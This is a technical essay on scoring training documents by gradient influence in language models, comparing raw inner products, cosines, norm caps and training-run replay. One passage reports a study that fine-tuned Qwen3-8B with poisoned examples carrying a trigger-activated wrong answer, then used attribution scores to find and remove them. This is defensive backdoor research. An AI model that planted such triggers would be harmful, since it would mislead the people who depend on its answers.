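Researchers have to infer how much normalization improves a ranking for a disposition. For a fact, they can check whether the few documents that state it rank first, but there is no such list for a disposition. Labels are the closest substitute, and they can disagree with the effect of retraining, as they did for bad advice. Normalization also helps less when gradient norms vary less, so it improves rankings less for a set of short answers in one style than for web pages.

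For dispositions, cosines and raw inner products have each beaten random removal in a retraining test. The tests used different data and models, so they don't show which is better.

These tests would also be poor at detecting a few outliers. Removing 20% of the career advice removes 1,180 pairs. If the first 100 ranked highly only because of their gradient norms, the other 1,080 could still be good choices, and the retrained model would behave almost as if the whole ranking were good. For Tulu 3, about 188,000 examples are removed, so a thousand outliers would be about half a percent of them. A raw score can therefore work well as a filter even when the top hundred documents, which a researcher would read to find the source of a behavior, have little to do with that behavior.

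## Choosing a score for the question being asked

Deleting a fifth of a dataset and reading its top hundred documents require different things from a ranking, and much of the disagreement about gradient length comes from treating them as one task. One side holds that length is part of a document's effect, so the document whose removal would change the disposition most belongs at the top, whatever else its removal would change. The other side holds that long gradients mostly carry approximation error and no specific information about the disposition. *Select or Project?* (2026), which compares compressed gradients as a way to explain a model's answers, supports part of the second view, arguing that a large norm can hide how well two gradients align.

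### The case for keeping the length

To first order, the effect of deleting a document grows with both its gradient length and its cosine, and only the raw score includes both. The predicted effect of deleting 1,000 documents is the sum of their raw scores divided by the size of the training set. Cosines can't be added this way because each one corresponds to a different change in its document's weight.

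Raw scores can also find the right documents. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The attack worked 80.9% of the time. They used average precision to measure how well several scores ranked the poisoned examples above the others. A random order had an average precision of about 0.105.

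| Score | Measured on the whole response | Measured on the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product, one-step | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| LESS, which uses cosines | 0.091 | 0.183 |
| TracIn, inner products summed over training | 0.481 | 0.872 |

Removing the top 10% of the training data by TracIn score, measured on the answer token, cut the attack's success rate to about 5% and hardly changed accuracy on clean questions. The choice between the inner product and LESS matters much less than the choice of what to measure, or whether to measure at more than one point in training.

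A ranking by gradient norm alone scored 0.115, almost the same as random, so the norm by itself contained almost no information about the backdoor. This supports part of the opposing claim, but a factor that doesn't identify the behavior can still change the size of a document's effect on it.

### The case from approximation error

The first-order estimate is also least reliable for large changes, such as those the outliers cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this error for models trained with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. The error grows with the square of the change that a document causes in the parameters, while the estimated effect grows only in proportion to the change. If the estimate is off by 1% for an ordinary document, it would be off by about 60% for one whose gradient is 60 times as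 long. On small image classifiers, the formula's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

However, a large error doesn't mean that the true effect is small. *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in Linear System Identification and LQR Control* (2025) analyzes linear models, where the exact effect of a removal has a formula. With a single parameter, if the removed item supplies a share δ of the total curvature, then

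exact change = first-order estimate / (1 − δ)

The real effect of an item that supplies half of the curvature is twice the estimate, so the raw score ranks it too low. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) also concludes that, in linear models, first-order estimates fail most for the most extreme data, and it uses exact formulas instead. Liu and Yang found the opposite error in language models, where some tokens with large gradients had almost no real effect. Because the errors can go either way, they are a good reason to retrain without a suspicious document before believing its score, but not to assume that the document doesn't matter.

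### What the cosine measures instead

Cosine similarity, like relative influence, compares documents as if each could change the model by the same small amount. That limit doesn't apply to deleting data, because each document contributed its actual gradient to training, whatever the gradient's size.

Li and colleagues separate this kind of disagreement from approximation error. They trained a logistic regression on small images of clothing, a model simple enough that they could accurately compute the effects of different interventions. Removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it extra weight. The ranking after one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the one predicted for a model that continues training to a new optimum. Two scores can therefore disagree without either being a bad estimate. Someone comparing a raw ranking with a cosine ranking has to decide which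 question to answer before judging which score is more accurate.

Relative influence suits cases where a developer removing data also wants to limit the total change to the model, for example to reduce flattery and change nothing else. In leave-one-out tests by Barshan and colleagues, removing the examples it chose affected the test image nearly as much as removing those chosen by the raw score, and changed the rest of the model far less. Cosines can also predict total effect better than raw scores do, as they did for the one-step training gains that Chang and colleagues measured, so the raw score's theoretical advantage needs checking on the model being studied.

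### How the training run weights documents

Neither score reproduces what happened in training, though both sides could cite it in support. Three parts of an ordinary training step change how much a document's length matters.

Averaging over the tokens in a batch makes a document's weight depend on the other documents in the batch. A 10-token answer gets 100 times as much weight in a batch of 320 tokens as in one of 32,000.

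The second is gradient clipping, which shortens the batch gradient to a fixed maximum length whenever it is longer. In this example, the batch gradient is the average of 32 document gradients, and its maximum length is 1. Thirty-one of the documents have gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions, and the length of the last document's gradient varies. The table shows the length of each document's contribution to the step, before multiplying by the learning rate.

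| Norm of the last document | Batch norm before clipping | Contribution of the last document | Contribution of each other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 1.88 | 0.996 | 0.017 |
| 600 | 18.75 | 1.000 | 0.0017 |

A document with a gradient norm of 60 or 600 counts about 32 times as much as a document in an ordinary batch. The raw score would make the one with norm 600 ten times as important as the one with norm 60, while unit normalization would give both the same weight as every other document. Either outlier also reduces the contributions of the other 31 documents in its batch, which neither score accounts for.

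The third is Adam's scaling, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, if the batch gradient for one parameter is normally about 1 in size, a batch with a gradient of 10 moves that parameter 9.5 times as far as usual, one with 100 moves it 30 times as far, and one with 1,000 only 32 times as far. The large square stays in the running average for hundreds of steps and shrinks the updates from later documents.

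To measure how much this matters, Deng and colleagues removed single examples from a training step, replayed the training, and compared the real effects with two estimates. Both estimates account for the whole training run, but one assumes plain gradient descent and the other models AdamW.

| Model and learning rate | Rank correlation, plain gradient descent assumed | Rank correlation, AdamW modeled |
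|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

Modeling the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in each case. The higher learning rate lowered both correlations, as expected for a first-order estimate, because larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the estimate is exact.

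Scaling a single document's gradient by Adam's formula is only a partial fix. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an attribution library, gives the per-example version, in which the document's own gradient enters the running average of squares. In training, the document was one of 32 or more in a batch, and the batch's average gradient was squared instead, so the document's gradient had to be much larger before the scaling limited it.

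### Capping the length, or reporting it separately

Clipping and Adam both leave ordinary gradients nearly in proportion and stop very long ones from counting more. A score can have the same shape if you cap each document's gradient norm at a threshold c:

capped score = q̄ᵀg × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Documents with norms below c keep their raw scores, so the scores of most documents on the list can still be summed to predict the effect of removing them. Documents with larger norms get c times their cosine, up to the constant factor ‖q̄‖. A very high c gives the raw ranking, and a c below every norm gives the cosine ranking. If the score includes the curvature matrix, the cap applies to the norm of H^(−1/2)g.

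In the flattery example, the norms are 1.02 for A, 6.02 for B and 1.04 for C. With c at the median, 1.04, the outlier B's score drops from 7 to 1.2, and A ranks first with 2.2. With c = 3, B scores 3.5 and ranks first again. A and B tie at c = 1.9, and the example gives no basis for choosing a value above or below that.

A cap meant to imitate training would be much looser. In the batch above, a document's contribution stops growing at about 32 times the ordinary norm, so B, at six times, would keep its full score. A cap at the median makes the list easier to read but does not model the training run. It therefore helps to rank the documents twice, with c at the median and at the 99th percentile, and see which ones leave the top hundred under the tighter cap, since those were there because of the length of their gradients. The case for capping rests on this arithmetic, and none of the retraining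 tests described earlier used a cap.

The other compromise is to measure the two factors separately. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), which traces the output of music-generating models, examines training pieces that score high across all outputs. It correlates these overall scores with the pieces' gradient norms and, separately, with their cosines to the average output gradient. It also divides each output's gradient by its norm before averaging, so that no single output sets the average's direction.

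By the same reasoning, a list that people will read should show each document's gradient norm and cosine in separate columns instead of a single raw score. Raw scores of 7 for B and 2.2 for A make B look like the clear winner. The separate columns show that B has a norm of 6.0 and a cosine of 0.52, while A has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.96, so B scores higher mainly because its gradient is large. Readers can still decide that gradient size matters.

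### Replaying the run

Differentiating through the training run itself avoids the choice. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training document a weight and computes how the final measurement changes with each weight. It saves the states of the run, starts from the gradient of the measurement at the end, and works backward one update at a time. At each step it records how the weights of the documents in that batch affected the update, and it adds up these contributions. The calculation includes batch composition, the learning rate and Adam's running averages, so there is no normalization to choose.

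A test of the method compared its predicted losses with the actual losses of models retrained without random 1% subsets of the data. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed, because they are linear extrapolations from the original run.

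Each measured quantity takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is too much for thousands of separate prompts, but a disposition averaged over 300 prompts is one quantity and needs only one backward pass. Quirke and colleagues did something similar for biosecurity knowledge. They took a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, scored every token against an average over benchmark questions, and retrained without the top 10%. The loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

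Replay can still misjudge outliers, though. In the clipping example, giving the document with norm 60 slightly less weight hardly changes the step, because clipping restores the batch to the same length and nearly the same direction. The derivative predicts that removing the document would take away 0.0085 of its 0.996 contribution. An exact derivative can therefore rank a saturated outlier as unimportant when deleting it would change the step completely. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to respond smoothly to the weights, and this example shows what goes wrong when it doesn't. For the few documents that matter most, rerunning training without them is safer.

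### TrackStar and MAGIC in the Wikipedia study

A direct comparison between normalized retrieval and replay would show how much the choice of score matters. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) come closest to one in *Small edits, large models*. They asked whether a group of volunteers influences what language models predict by adding material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They used TrackStar, which scores by cosine, and MAGIC, with 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people.

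The two methods did not score the same documents, and they used different models.

| | TrackStar | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 72: 36 edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles | 236: 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on the documents |
| Edits at the top, animal welfare questions | 68% of the top five | 10 of the top 10, in all five runs |
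| Edits at the top, general questions | 52% of the top five | 4 to 6 of the top 10 |

Half of the documents in each set are edits, so chance is 50%. Both methods rank the edits high for questions about animal welfare but not for other questions about the same companies. The study doesn't show whether the methods order individual documents alike, because it didn't score the same list with both and doesn't report a correlation between them.

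MAGIC's cleaner result isn't evidence that replay is more accurate. Its comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart from animal welfare text than another section of the same article is. MAGIC also computed one ranking for all 80 questions, whereas the TrackStar figure averages 80 separate rankings, each with the noise of a single question.

The five MAGIC runs differed only in the order of the training documents, but that changed the ranks of individual documents. A section on Olive Garden's promise to stop buying eggs from battery cages was in the top ten in four runs, and several other sections made the top ten in three. Yet in each run the scores predicted the effect of removing subsets with a rank correlation of 1.00. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that such a score describes only the run it came from, so a ranking may not carry over to another seed. The average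 of several runs is therefore a fairer standard for judging a cosine ranking than any single run.

Comparisons on shared data measure each method's accuracy but do not isolate the effect of normalization. In the GPT-2 retraining test by Quirke and colleagues, TrackStar's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the real effects, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC. But TrackStar compressed its gradients and EK-FAC did not. The test also adds up the scores of the removed documents, which puts any cosine score, such as TrackStar's, at a disadvantage.

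### Four uses

If the question is how removing documents affects a disposition, the test is to retrain without them. When Paulo and colleagues filtered out bad advice, they used four initializations and three data orders for each condition. They also repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant, which barely changed the results. Without that control, part of a drop in the disposition could be due to the shorter training run.

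When documents are being selected for a new training run, that run will have its own batches and optimizer states, so a document's gradient length in the old model is a weaker guide to its effect. *CompassPlay* (2026), in which one model writes training problems for another, compares the inner product and the cosine as rewards for the problem writer. On problems unlike the training set, the inner-product run led for much of training, but the cosine run overtook it around step 160. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine run averaged 58.3% accuracy on problems like the training set and 48.1% on problems unlike it, against 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner-product run. This was one pair of runs with one seed, but the result agrees with the tests of LESS.

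Normalizing scores by gradient length is useful for explaining a behavior, because it favors documents about that behavior. Someone cleaning a corpus needs unnormalized scores, since normalization hides the large-gradient documents they are looking for.

| Use | Document gradients | Prompt gradients | Check to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Raw, with the loss summed or averaged as in training, and norms capped at about the 99th percentile | Raw if the target is average log-probability; capped at the median length if it is a rate | Retrain without the top documents and without a random set of equal size, with several seeds | Change in the disposition against random removal, and change in other abilities |
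| Explanation to a reader | Unit length, after H^(−1/2) on both sides if the score uses curvature | Unit length, or capped at the median | Rank again for control prompts with the same answer format | Cosine and norm in separate columns, with scores on individual prompts for the top documents |
| Data selection | Unit length | Unit length; standardized scores if selecting for several behaviors at once | Train on the selection and on a random set with the same number of tokens | Gain over random, and the average length of the selected documents |
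| Outlier detection | Raw | Unit length, for about 20 unrelated behaviors | Count how often each document lands at either end of the rankings | Norm, token count and loss per token, with the number of behaviors affected |
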